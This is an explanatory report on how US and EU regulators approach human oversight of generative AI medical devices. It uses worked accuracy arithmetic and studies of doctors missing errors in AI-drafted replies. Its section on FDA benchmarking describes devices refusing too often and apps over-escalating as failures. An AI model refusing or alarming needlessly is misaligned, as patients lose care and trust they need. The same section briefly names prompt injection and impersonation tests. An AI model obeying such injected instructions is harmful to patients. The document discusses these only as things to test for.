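# Human review, autonomy and user prompts in generative AI medical devices

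## What a generative AI clinical device is and who controls it

A generative AI medical device is software with a medical purpose that uses a model that can generate new text, speech or images. These devices can draft a doctor's reply to a patient, write up an X-ray, interview someone about symptoms or coach a person with diabetes. Earlier medical AI mostly measures and sorts, for example by outlining a tumour on a scan or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. A generative model writes a new answer each time, and nobody can list in advance everything it might write. It therefore matters who reads the answer, what they can check it against, and whether they can stop it from taking effect.

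In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. It brought generative AI to its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), and has yet to turn them into policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026) suggests that formal policy could take several months or years.

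### When software is a medical device

Under the legal definition in FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), a product is a device if the people responsible for it intend it for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition also covers products that affect the structure or function of the body by means other than chemical action. Congress has excluded some software, including programs for a health facility's administration and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) also lists exclusions for patient records, the storage and display of data, and some limited decision support, which is subject to a separate legal test.

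"Intended use" legally means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA infers that intent from the firm's claims, the product's design and how the firm distributes it. Two products can therefore run identical code even though only one is a device. A chat program sold for general tips on sleep and exercise probably falls outside the definition, but if the company advertises the same program for adjusting blood-pressure medicine, it is offering a device. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) likewise warns investors that a single marketing claim can change the regulatory analysis without any change in the technology. How customers use a product is weaker evidence of intent. A firm's knowledge that clinicians use an authorised device for another purpose does not, alone, give the device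 a new intended use.

A program that sends reminders to people with a chronic disease may meet the definition of a device, but the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against it because the risk is low. The agency calls this "enforcement discretion". It concentrates on software that analyses an individual patient's data and gives a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. Devices fall into Class I, II or III, with stricter controls for the higher classes. A manufacturer with a low- to moderate-risk product usually files a 510(k), which compares the product with one already legally on the market. If no comparable product exists, the manufacturer files a De Novo request. High-risk devices need full premarket approval.

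Generative models can make it unclear where a product's intended use ends. The FDA gives the example of a phone app that lets a person enter a herb and a drug and reports any interactions found in the literature. The agency does not enforce device rules against such an app. If the app used a generative model without adequate controls, it could also recommend a different herb and drug as treatment, which is a device function the company did not plan. It could also hallucinate, which means producing false content that looks authentic, such as an invented interaction.

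Scribes, the programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, are harder to classify. Ong and colleagues concluded that a scribe is not a device in the United States, probably is one in the United Kingdom and possibly is one in the European Union. They are uneasy about the American classification because a scribe has to interpret clinical information to summarise it, and later clinicians may act on the summary. The FDA has also recognised that one hallucination can turn a summary of what the doctor said into a diagnosis the doctor never raised.

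The FDA uses the term "generative AI-enabled device" only for devices in which a generative model is integral to the output or function. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled devices. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counts UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language-model device. Innolitics also describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, meaning program logic that always gives the same output for the same input, so perhaps officials do not regard the language model as integral. Other generative products reach patients without authorisation, either because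 their makers keep to functions outside the device rules or because they take part in an FDA pilot that waives premarket review while companies collect data.

### The layers of a generative device

A hypothetical device answers patients' messages about their home blood-pressure readings. A patient types, "162 over 95 this morning, should I take an extra pill?" This text is the prompt, and it passes through several stages before anyone sees a reply.

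An input filter first scans the message for content such as signs of an emergency, and may divert it to a telephone line. The software then fetches the patient's medication list and recent readings from the hospital's records. It adds these to a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the patient normally does not see ("answer questions about home readings; do not change doses"). A foundation model, which is a general-purpose model often supplied by another company, generates a reply from the combined text. An output filter checks the reply and might block any sentence that contains a dose. The rest goes to the patient or a nurse.

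| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Generates the words | The supplier; the manufacturer, by choosing, fine-tuning or replacing a model |
| Sampling settings | Set how much chance enters the choice of words | The manufacturer, within the supplier's limits |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions on role and scope | The manufacturer, sometimes the hospital |
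| Retrieved records | Supply facts about the patient or passages from guidelines | The hospital, which decides what to connect; clinicians and patients, through what they enter |
| Input and output filters | Block, divert or replace text | The manufacturer; the supplier, for filters of its own |
| User's prompt | Supplies the question and whatever details the user includes | The clinician or the patient |

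Legal responsibility is much more concentrated than the power to make changes. FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, which predates generative devices, holds that a manufacturer who builds on someone else's program gives up control of that program's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. Covington reads the 2026 paper as taking the same position, that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and not only the foundation model. According to the FDA, as quoted by Innolitics, the device to be evaluated is the one "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use". This seems right on technical grounds. If the system prompt in the blood-pressure example were replaced with one that permits dose changes, the foundation model's exam scores would stay the same, but the device would become a different and more dangerous product.

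Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights a problem from the FDA's paper, that the supplier of the underlying model can update it on its own initiative. The manufacturer may then be selling a device that behaves differently from the one it tested. The supplier can also discontinue the model or restrict its use in health care, as Legal 500 points out. Manufacturers can negotiate for advance notice and for the right to stay on a fixed version. They can also test for changes themselves. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a cloud supplier's model. Manufacturers can cover changes they foresee with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the FDA clears in advance so that they need no new submission.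 These plans suit the manufacturer's own updates better than unexpected changes by a supplier.

Some devices send queries to consumer AI services that are not medical devices. The FDA (2024) asked its advisers how to monitor such a design after launch. This could be difficult because the manufacturer may know little about the service beyond its replies.

Hospitals also add uncertainty. If each one connects different records or edits the instructions, there are soon several versions of the device to monitor. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". She expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

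### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. The temperature, a setting usually in the manufacturer's hands, controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. If candidate i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

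pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "wait" and "call", with invented scores of 1 and 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, it writes "wait" 73% of the time and "call" 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and as T approaches zero the probability of "wait" approaches 100%. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely choice near the start can change the rest of the reply. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude the least likely tokens before the model selects one. The FDA lists temperature, top-k and top-p among the design details that a manufacturer may have to supply.

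Ong and colleagues note that setting the temperature to zero does not completely stop outputs from varying. One known cause is rounding. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the arithmetic shifts with the load. The resulting differences in the last decimal place can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. This complicates the older regulatory idea of a locked model, which the FDA defines as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. A generative model with frozen parameters does not change with use, but it can still give different outputs for the same input.

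More often, I suspect, the input only looks the same.

The patient's typed question is a small part of what reaches the model. When two patients send identical words, the model also receives their records, which differ. If the same patient asks again a week later, the system prompt or the model may have changed, and in a long conversation every earlier turn is also input. The FDA observes that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response too. Since users can type anything, the agency considers it unreasonable to expect a test of every conceivable input. According to Innolitics, the agency's 2026 paper instead proposes testing a device with repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs and long conversations. For someone who reviews the device's work, a good answer yesterday is therefore only partial evidence about the answer to the same question today.

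### Three arrangements of human control

Clinics and companies can place a person in three different positions relative to the output. The blood-pressure device could run under any of them.

- **Human in the loop.** A person must approve or change an output before it takes effect. The device drafts a reply, and a nurse reads it, edits it and sends it. If the nurse does nothing, the patient receives nothing.
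- **Supervision by exception.** The device replies to the patient itself, and a nurse steps in on an alert or after reviewing the record. If the nurse does nothing, the reply stands.
- **Autonomous function.** The reply takes effect and no person reviews it individually. The company may still track complaints or overall error rates.

These labels apply to individual functions, so one product can have several. The same device might answer questions about cuff size autonomously but hold its answers about medication for a nurse to review. The FDA treats a device's level of autonomy and the user's degree of control as design information it needs. Its 2026 paper proposes rating devices by their independence and the consequences of a wrong output, taken together.

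Sometimes only the patient reads the output. Patients have some control because they can ignore the advice, but they are often badly placed to judge it. According to an article in the National Law Review, a patient may rely more heavily on the answer than a health professional, who may recognise a questionable response and check it against other clinical information. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives patients' limited expertise as a reason for tighter controls on devices that address them directly.

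Competence and time are two of the four things a reviewer needs. A nurse with 90 drafts to approve will take half an hour if she spends 20 seconds on each, and three hours if she spends two minutes on each. A clinic that budgets only half an hour in effect limits how closely she can read them.

The reviewer also needs access to the source data. A nurse who sees only the draft can tell whether it sounds plausible, but she has to open the medication list to check whether the patient takes the drug it mentions. With AI scribes, the source is a conversation, which may no longer be available when a second doctor reads the note. Ong and colleagues warn that hallucinations left uncorrected in one note can pass into later ones, where nobody can trace them.

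Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop the action in time to prevent harm. Someone who reads transcripts the next morning can correct bad advice, but the patient may already have taken a pill because of it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. It can make a review fail even when the reviewer has the necessary time, skill, data and authority.

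### Accuracy after review

A little arithmetic shows when review can be expected to help. Let a be the model's accuracy, o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, and r the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. Accuracy after review is then

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the correct outputs that survive review, and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer repairs. The table uses invented values, r = 0.4 and o = 0.02: the reviewer fixes four errors in ten and spoils one correct output in fifty. (Later trials with clinicians supply measured rates of missed errors.)

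| Model's accuracy | Correct outputs spoiled, per 1,000 | Wrong outputs repaired, per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 80 | 0.864 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 | 0.951 |
| 0.99 | about 20 | 4 | 0.974 |

Review is clearly worthwhile with the weakest model. When the model's accuracy is 0.95, the same reviewer adds only one correct output per thousand, and at 0.99 review lowers accuracy. The break-even accuracy is a = r/(r + o), where r is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects and o is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Here it is about 0.952. Above it, a clinic gains more than one might expect from getting reviewers to leave correct outputs alone. At 0.99, even a reviewer who corrected every error would lower accuracy to 0.980, because spoiling 2% of the correct outputs would introduce more errors than the model made.

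The formula also covers arrangements with less human involvement. For an autonomous function, r and o are both zero, so accuracy is simply a. Under supervision by exception, r is the share of wrong outputs that trigger an alert multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer repairs. If alerts fire on half the wrong outputs and the reviewer repairs 80% of them, r is again 0.4. If alerts also fire on a tenth of the correct outputs and the reviewer spoils 2% of those, o drops to 0.002. A model at 0.95 then ends up at 0.968, which is better than if she had read everything. That result holds only if alerts catch half the errors and repairs are made before the errors cause harm.

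These figures don't account for the severity of errors. At 0.95 the reviewer repairs 20 outputs and spoils 19, so whether the review is worth her time depends on which errors are more serious. It is worthwhile if she corrects wrong doses and muddles explanations of cuff size, but the clinic should stop the review if she does the reverse. The figures also leave out delay, so a reply that was correct on Monday still counts as correct if it isn't approved until Thursday.

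The formula also assumes that r stays fixed as a rises, which may be its most doubtful assumption. A reviewer who finds an error in every fifth draft has a reason to read closely, but may begin to skim if errors appear only in every twentieth. If r falls from 0.4 to 0.3 as a rises to 0.95, accuracy after review is 0.946, slightly lower than the model's accuracy without review.

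## The FDA's 2026 proposal to rate devices by independence and consequence

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed human review at its first meeting, in November 2024. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records the members' view that a human in the loop, with sufficient training, is "essential to ensure safety". The members wanted manufacturers to tell the agency whether a person is meant to be in the loop, how that person would work with the device, and what expertise the person needs.

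The members were less confident that people would review well. They called clinician training important but not necessarily sufficient, and they thought that human-like text could lead users to rely on a device too much. Danielle Bitterman, who spoke about the risks of language models, warned of automation bias among clinicians, and a committee member, Thomas Maddox, asked how to manage it. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), another speaker suggested a phased approach to auditing and monitoring outputs. An audit can reveal that reviewers are approving errors, but not how to prevent it.

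Michael Schlosser of HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, wanted designers to be open about how a system works, show how uncertain it is, give the reviewer an active part, train reviewers, help them trust the system only as far as it deserves, and collect their feedback. HCA had a tool for handing patients over between nursing shifts, which Schlosser said was not a medical device. Users scored it for factuality, coverage, organisation, conciseness and helpfulness, and HCA used the scores to improve it. Schlosser also argued for testing the whole system, including the person, and not just the model.

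Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners described a study of a generative system that writes the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report. A panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports and compared the AI's version with the one a radiologist had edited. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024) reports clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI-generated impressions and in 1% after the radiologist's review. The same minutes also give the second figure as 0.5%, without explanation. Depending on which figure is correct, review removed 79% or 90% of the errors, about twice the share assumed in the earlier worked example.

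These numbers are encouraging, but a hospital would also want to know how often radiologists err when they write the impression themselves. Pratik Shah, a committee member, asked for a baseline. Kottler cited published error rates of 5% to 30%, which may not count errors in the same way. She attributed a 1.7% error rate in her own data to clinicians whose mistakes the AI had mirrored. The minutes do not include the model's name. Kottler concluded that it may not be appropriate for generative AI to work autonomously in radiology.

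The committee also discussed tracking the errors that clinicians correct once a device is in use. Peter Elkin, another member, cautioned that a single clinician's correction may be wrong. A draft with no corrections may have been right, or nobody may have read it.

### The two axes

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, grew out of that meeting and is neither guidance nor policy. In a notice on the paper's web page, the FDA says it is not proposing any policy change or communicating what evidence it will expect from manufacturers. It also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

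The paper is 30 pages long and has 26 numbered questions for commenters. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the paper's risk framework starts with what the function does and how serious the consequences could be if its output is wrong. The FDA uses each of these as one axis of a grid.

Mondaq lists four positions on the activity axis:

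1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. The four positions do not correspond exactly to the three arrangements of human control described earlier. A doctor who must sign every order and a doctor who receives an alert afterwards would presumably both count as supervising, although only the one who signs can be sure of stopping a wrong order. A draft reply that waits for a nurse's approval might count either as information that directs the nurse or as a supervised action.

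The consequences axis runs from limited to severe. The table places the FDA's examples on both axes, as Mondaq and Innolitics describe them. The FDA uses the cardiovascular score to illustrate the activity axis, so the score's consequence rating in the table is an inference.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of relying on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Non-directive information | Lower (inferred) |
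| Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Action-directing information | Lower |
| Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Action-directing information | Higher |
| Advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin | Action-directing information | Higher |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower |
| Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke | Autonomous action | Higher |

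Ordering an antibiotic for a sore throat and ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke are the same kind of activity, but they carry very different risks. The clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding, and doctors have little time to decide whether to give it. Most wrong antibiotic prescriptions for a sore throat do far less harm.

The insulin app and the antibiotic system are harder to compare because the app only gives information, while the antibiotic system acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) likens the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. Lenz reasons that as a function becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm.

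The severity of a device's errors can outweigh its autonomy. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the insulin app and the autonomous antibiotic prescriber are each wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000. Patients notice two of the wrong insulin answers and act on the other 18, while nobody catches any of the wrong prescriptions. If a wrong insulin dose does ten times as much harm on average as a wrong antibiotic, the insulin app causes 180 units of harm and the prescriber causes 20.

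The grid shows which of two functions is riskier only when one is at least as far along both axes, because it has no formula for combining them. Insulin advice has more serious consequences and antibiotic prescribing is more autonomous, so ranking them requires deciding how much each axis counts. If activity is scored from 1 to 4 and consequences from 1 to 3, insulin advice gets a 2 and a 3, and antibiotic prescribing gets a 4 and a 1. Multiplying the scores makes insulin advice riskier, 6 to 4, but adding them produces a tie at 5.

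Accuracy does not appear on the grid either. An insulin app that errs in 2% of cases belongs in the same place as one that errs in 0.1%. This is defensible if the FDA uses the position to decide how much evidence a company must produce, since that evidence would reveal the error rate. But Covington points out that the agency has not described the scrutiny it might expect in each region of the grid. It also has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or which generative functions are devices.

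### Disclaimers, drifting conversations and unnecessary alarms

Whether an output gives information or directs action depends on its substance. According to Hall Render, the FDA thinks an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personalised or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

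The blood-pressure device described earlier could tell a patient that doctors sometimes change the dose when readings stay high. It could also write, "Many people on your dose with readings like yours take a second tablet. Talk to your doctor." The second reply doesn't tell the patient to take another tablet, but a worried patient with tablets at hand could easily read it that way. The advice to talk to a doctor does little to prevent this, though it lets the manufacturer say later that it gave a warning.

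Conversations complicate the rating because a user's requests can change along the way. A patient might begin by asking what the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading mean and, ten messages later, ask which pill to skip. The FDA is considering how to assess such a device over realistic conversations, which would prevent a company from basing the rating on a harmless opening exchange. Users' prompts also help determine where a device belongs on the grid, because patients could use the same software for information or for direction.

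The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients are riskier than functions for professionals because patients have difficulty judging an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has similar questions about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. The idea resembles the independent-review test in the FDA's separate policy on clinical decision support. Even a specialist often cannot tell from the number alone whether a device's measurement or laboratory result is right, and the FDA may rate these functions higher even though they do not direct anyone to act.

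Innolitics and Mondaq describe these adjustments as moves up the consequences axis, which is odd, because an insulin overdose does the same damage whether or not the patient could have spotted the mistake. Being able to spot it changes the chance that someone catches the error before it does harm, which has more to do with oversight and so with the activity axis. If the FDA mixes the two axes, a manufacturer will not know from a high rating whether it needs a better reviewer or should avoid the task altogether.

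Escalation means passing a patient to a human or to more urgent care. Under-escalation delays care that a patient needs, while over-escalation leads to unnecessary care, anxiety and wasted resources, and can reduce trust over time.

An overcautious device can endanger even the patients it is meant to protect if users stop trusting it. Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain to an app and 50 of them have an emergency. An app that sends everyone to hospital identifies all 50, but also sends 950 people who did not need to go. A more selective app might identify 48 of the emergencies and wrongly send 190 of the others. Two people with emergencies would stay at home if everyone followed the selective app's advice, compared with five if one user in ten learned to ignore the app that sends everyone.

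### Tests that bear on control

The FDA would evaluate the finished device in two stages, which it compares to the training and credentialing of clinicians. The first stage, benchmarking, would take place outside patient care and could cover ten kinds of ability, depending on the device's intended use and risk. Several of the ten that Innolitics lists concern what happens when a device should stop or hand over.

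One set of tests would check whether the device stays within its scope. Testers would try adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation, long conversations that drift off topic, and prompt injection, which hides instructions to the model in the text it processes. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. The blood-pressure device should refuse to change a dose for someone who claims to be a nurse, but it should still answer that person's question about cuff size.

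Another set concerns uncertainty. The FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, and it would test whether the device defers to a clinician when it should. This is compatible with the agency's scepticism about "talk to your doctor", because a device that really defers does so instead of answering, rather than adding a disclaimer to its answer. How much deferral helps depends on who is available. A nurse on the ward can take over at once, but a patient alone at night may just rephrase the question.

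The remaining tests of this kind apply to agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use external tools. Such a system would have to keep its plans within safe limits, recognise tool errors, and include human checkpoints before irreversible actions. For a stroke patient, an agent could collect the records and prepare the orders by itself, but a person would have to check them before anyone gave the drug.

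A benchmark can show that the device stops at the checkpoint, but not that the doctor there reads anything before approving the order. A device can therefore pass even when the doctor approves the order within two seconds, which leaves the patient no safer than an autonomous system would.

Only some of the five methods in the second stage, clinical confirmation, could address this. Retrospective evaluation applies the device to past patients' data, and "shadow deployment" runs it in a working clinic while hiding its outputs from those providing care. Since no clinician relies on the outputs, these methods measure the model's accuracy but not how many errors a reviewer would repair or introduce. Conversations with actors playing patients test the device's side of an exchange. Clinicians who adjudicate its answers are acting as examiners and may read far more carefully than they would in a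 busy clinic.

Prospective studies can directly measure how well human review works if they record what clinicians do with wrong outputs. The FDA has suggested that it might not always require a prospective study. A supervised device could therefore reach patients without anyone having tested how well its human supervisor catches errors, even if its model had been well tested, despite Schlosser's 2024 advice to evaluate the two together.

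The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might rerun the benchmarks, watch for declining performance and have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs. The agency also raises the possibility of using software to supervise other software, though someone would need to evaluate the supervising software too. Innolitics, which advises manufacturers, strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of the model and one test population. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will adopt it. She writes that the agency has previously offered to let manufacturers fill gaps with later data but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to allow it.

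Sampling is weak protection against rare errors. If one output in 500 is dangerous and clinicians review 200, they have a 67% chance of seeing no dangerous output. They would need to review about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that includes device manufacturers, model suppliers and health systems, filed its letter on the final day, 19 October. It supports the idea of two axes but has several objections to how the FDA would use them.

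The Chamber's first complaint is that the criteria are too vague. It agrees that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but wants the FDA to explain what does, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. Otherwise, two companies could rate similar devices differently, and the agency's reviewers would have no common standard for deciding which company was right. The draft reply awaiting a nurse's approval is a good example of the difficulty. The Chamber seems right, and adding examples would take the FDA little effort.

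The Chamber also warns that if a slight change in how a company describes a device leads to much heavier requirements, companies may design devices to avoid the stricter category instead of reducing the risk. It would prefer requirements that rise gradually, and it opposes using the grid as a new classification system or as an automatic trigger for a particular route to market. The warning is reasonable, but the FDA has not written the requirements that would apply. The agency describes directiveness as a continuum, and whether requirements increase abruptly across the grid will depend on what it sets for each region.

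The dispute over patients is more fundamental. The Chamber does not want the FDA to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It asks the agency to consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that reviewer is.

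The comparison is sound, but it changes the activity and the urgency as well as the user, so it does not show that the type of user is irrelevant. If a patient and a pharmacist receive the same mistaken recommendation to double a dose, the pharmacist is more likely to notice the error. A presumption that a manufacturer could rebut with evidence would accommodate both points.

Giving credit for a reviewer's presence and qualifications could also create the incentive the Chamber warns about. A company could lower its device's rating by adding a qualified nurse who has 20 seconds per case and no access to the patient's records. The FDA would need to ask what the nurse can see, how long she has and whether she can stop the output. Preferably, it would also ask how many planted errors she catches.

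At the 2024 hearing, before the grid existed, Frederick Chen of the American Medical Association said he wanted AI to support clinical judgment without replacing it. The committee's chair noted the association's emphasis on human oversight in higher-risk uses. That position is fairly consistent with the activity axis. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further, arguing that the FDA should presume some generative devices to be Class III or create new and more rigorous routes to approval. The Chamber, by contrast, opposes presumptions and automatic triggers.

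Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, proposed treating patients as humans in the loop. She wanted them to have access to AI outputs that inform their care and a structured way to report errors. Patients often know things a reviewer cannot see, such as which tablets they actually take, so they may catch errors a clinician would miss. But it would be risky to rely on them as the main safeguard for a device that advises them directly.

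Lenz writes that the FDA discusses how to judge performance but not how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. This problem comes before the others because a company normally derives its pass marks from those requirements, which state what the device must do.

### Human oversight as a duty in the European Union

Human oversight affects a device's rating in the FDA's grid, whereas the European Union's AI Act makes it a legal duty. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, level of autonomy and context of use.

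Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output from a medical device. Supervision by exception could satisfy it, provided the supervisor can understand what is happening and intervene. A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they do not mention time, unless "support" is taken to include it.

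The EU's AI Act also covers devices with little autonomy. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), includes systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Whether a device counts as high-risk depends largely on how Europe certifies it. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* explains that the main route to high-risk status applies when an independent certification body must assess the device and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Both a drafting tool and an autonomous prescriber could meet that test.

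If the blood-pressure device answered patients on its own, its American manufacturer might face a higher rating and have to produce more evidence. In Europe, assuming the device was high-risk, the manufacturer would also have to give someone the means to monitor and stop it, however accurate it was. That duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, which should include medical devices.

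## Drafts that a clinician must approve: messages, record summaries and radiology reports

Drafting tools write text that a clinician then edits or signs. Only signed text takes effect, so the clinician can stop any error she notices.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, uses AI to draft replies to messages sent through its secure patient portal. GPT-3.5 Turbo first classifies each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own system prompt, to which the software adds the message and parts of the patient's chart, such as allergies, medicines and upcoming appointments. GPT-4 then writes a draft. The doctor sees the draft alongside the message and can edit it or start from a blank reply, but cannot send the draft with one click. Doctors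 had no access to the prompts, so they could not tell which instructions had led to an odd draft.

### Which drafting tools are devices

The Groningen team considers its tool to be outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation because the tool has no medical purpose and gives no decision support, and a doctor always reviews its output. The team's own example makes this doubtful, because the draft told a patient when to take a test, which is clinical advice even if a doctor approves it. The patient had written about a stool test after a norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, and the doctor changed this to four weeks after the virus.

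American hospitals also use reply-drafting tools. The FDA has authorised no generative AI-enabled devices, according to the government spokesperson quoted earlier, so these hospitals and their suppliers presumably regard the tools as administrative. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, the exemption for decision-support software depends partly on whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, as Mondaq notes. A doctor with the patient's message and chart open can often do that. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a company that wants to sell a tool for drafting X-ray reports needs the FDA's authorisation.

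In Britain, at least one tool that summarises records is a registered device, though in the lowest risk class.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested how well doctors check drafted replies, in a simulation that appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, edited them as needed and "sent" them. Fourteen were sound. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the other four:

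- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so about a third of the errors were repaired, slightly below the share of 0.4 assumed in the earlier worked example. One doctor corrected all four faulty drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error.

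Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A clinic that treats edits as proof of checking would have counted those replies as checked.

In the survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced cognitive workload. Three quarters thought the drafts were safe to use, and 70% called them accurate. Satisfaction surveys are cheap, and hospitals often rely on them when they pilot software, but a hospital would have learned almost nothing about the errors from this one.

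Biro's team suspects that the sound drafts made the doctors check less carefully, even though more than one draft in five was faulty. If a better model had produced fewer faulty drafts, the doctors might have missed a larger share of them. But they may also have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer. All 20 worked from drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing alone. Some would probably have given the old vaccine advice from memory.

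In an earlier simulation in cancer care, six radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patient messages. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The doctors' replies also became more alike when they had a draft to work from, which suggests that they were adopting some of the model's judgment along with its wording. Danielle Bitterman, who warned the FDA's advisers about automation bias, said in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* that a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

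### Drafts in working clinics

Doctors in a working clinic can ignore a draft, and many do. In the live American deployments that Hu and colleagues reviewed, all using GPT-4, staff typically used 12% to 20% of drafts. One of these hospitals recorded an overall use rate of 17.5% and a rate of 2.6% for drafts sent with little or no editing. If both percentages refer to all drafts, about 15% of the drafts that staff used went out nearly as the model had written them. That is well below the rate in Biro's simulation, perhaps because a doctor who dislikes a draft in real life starts again.

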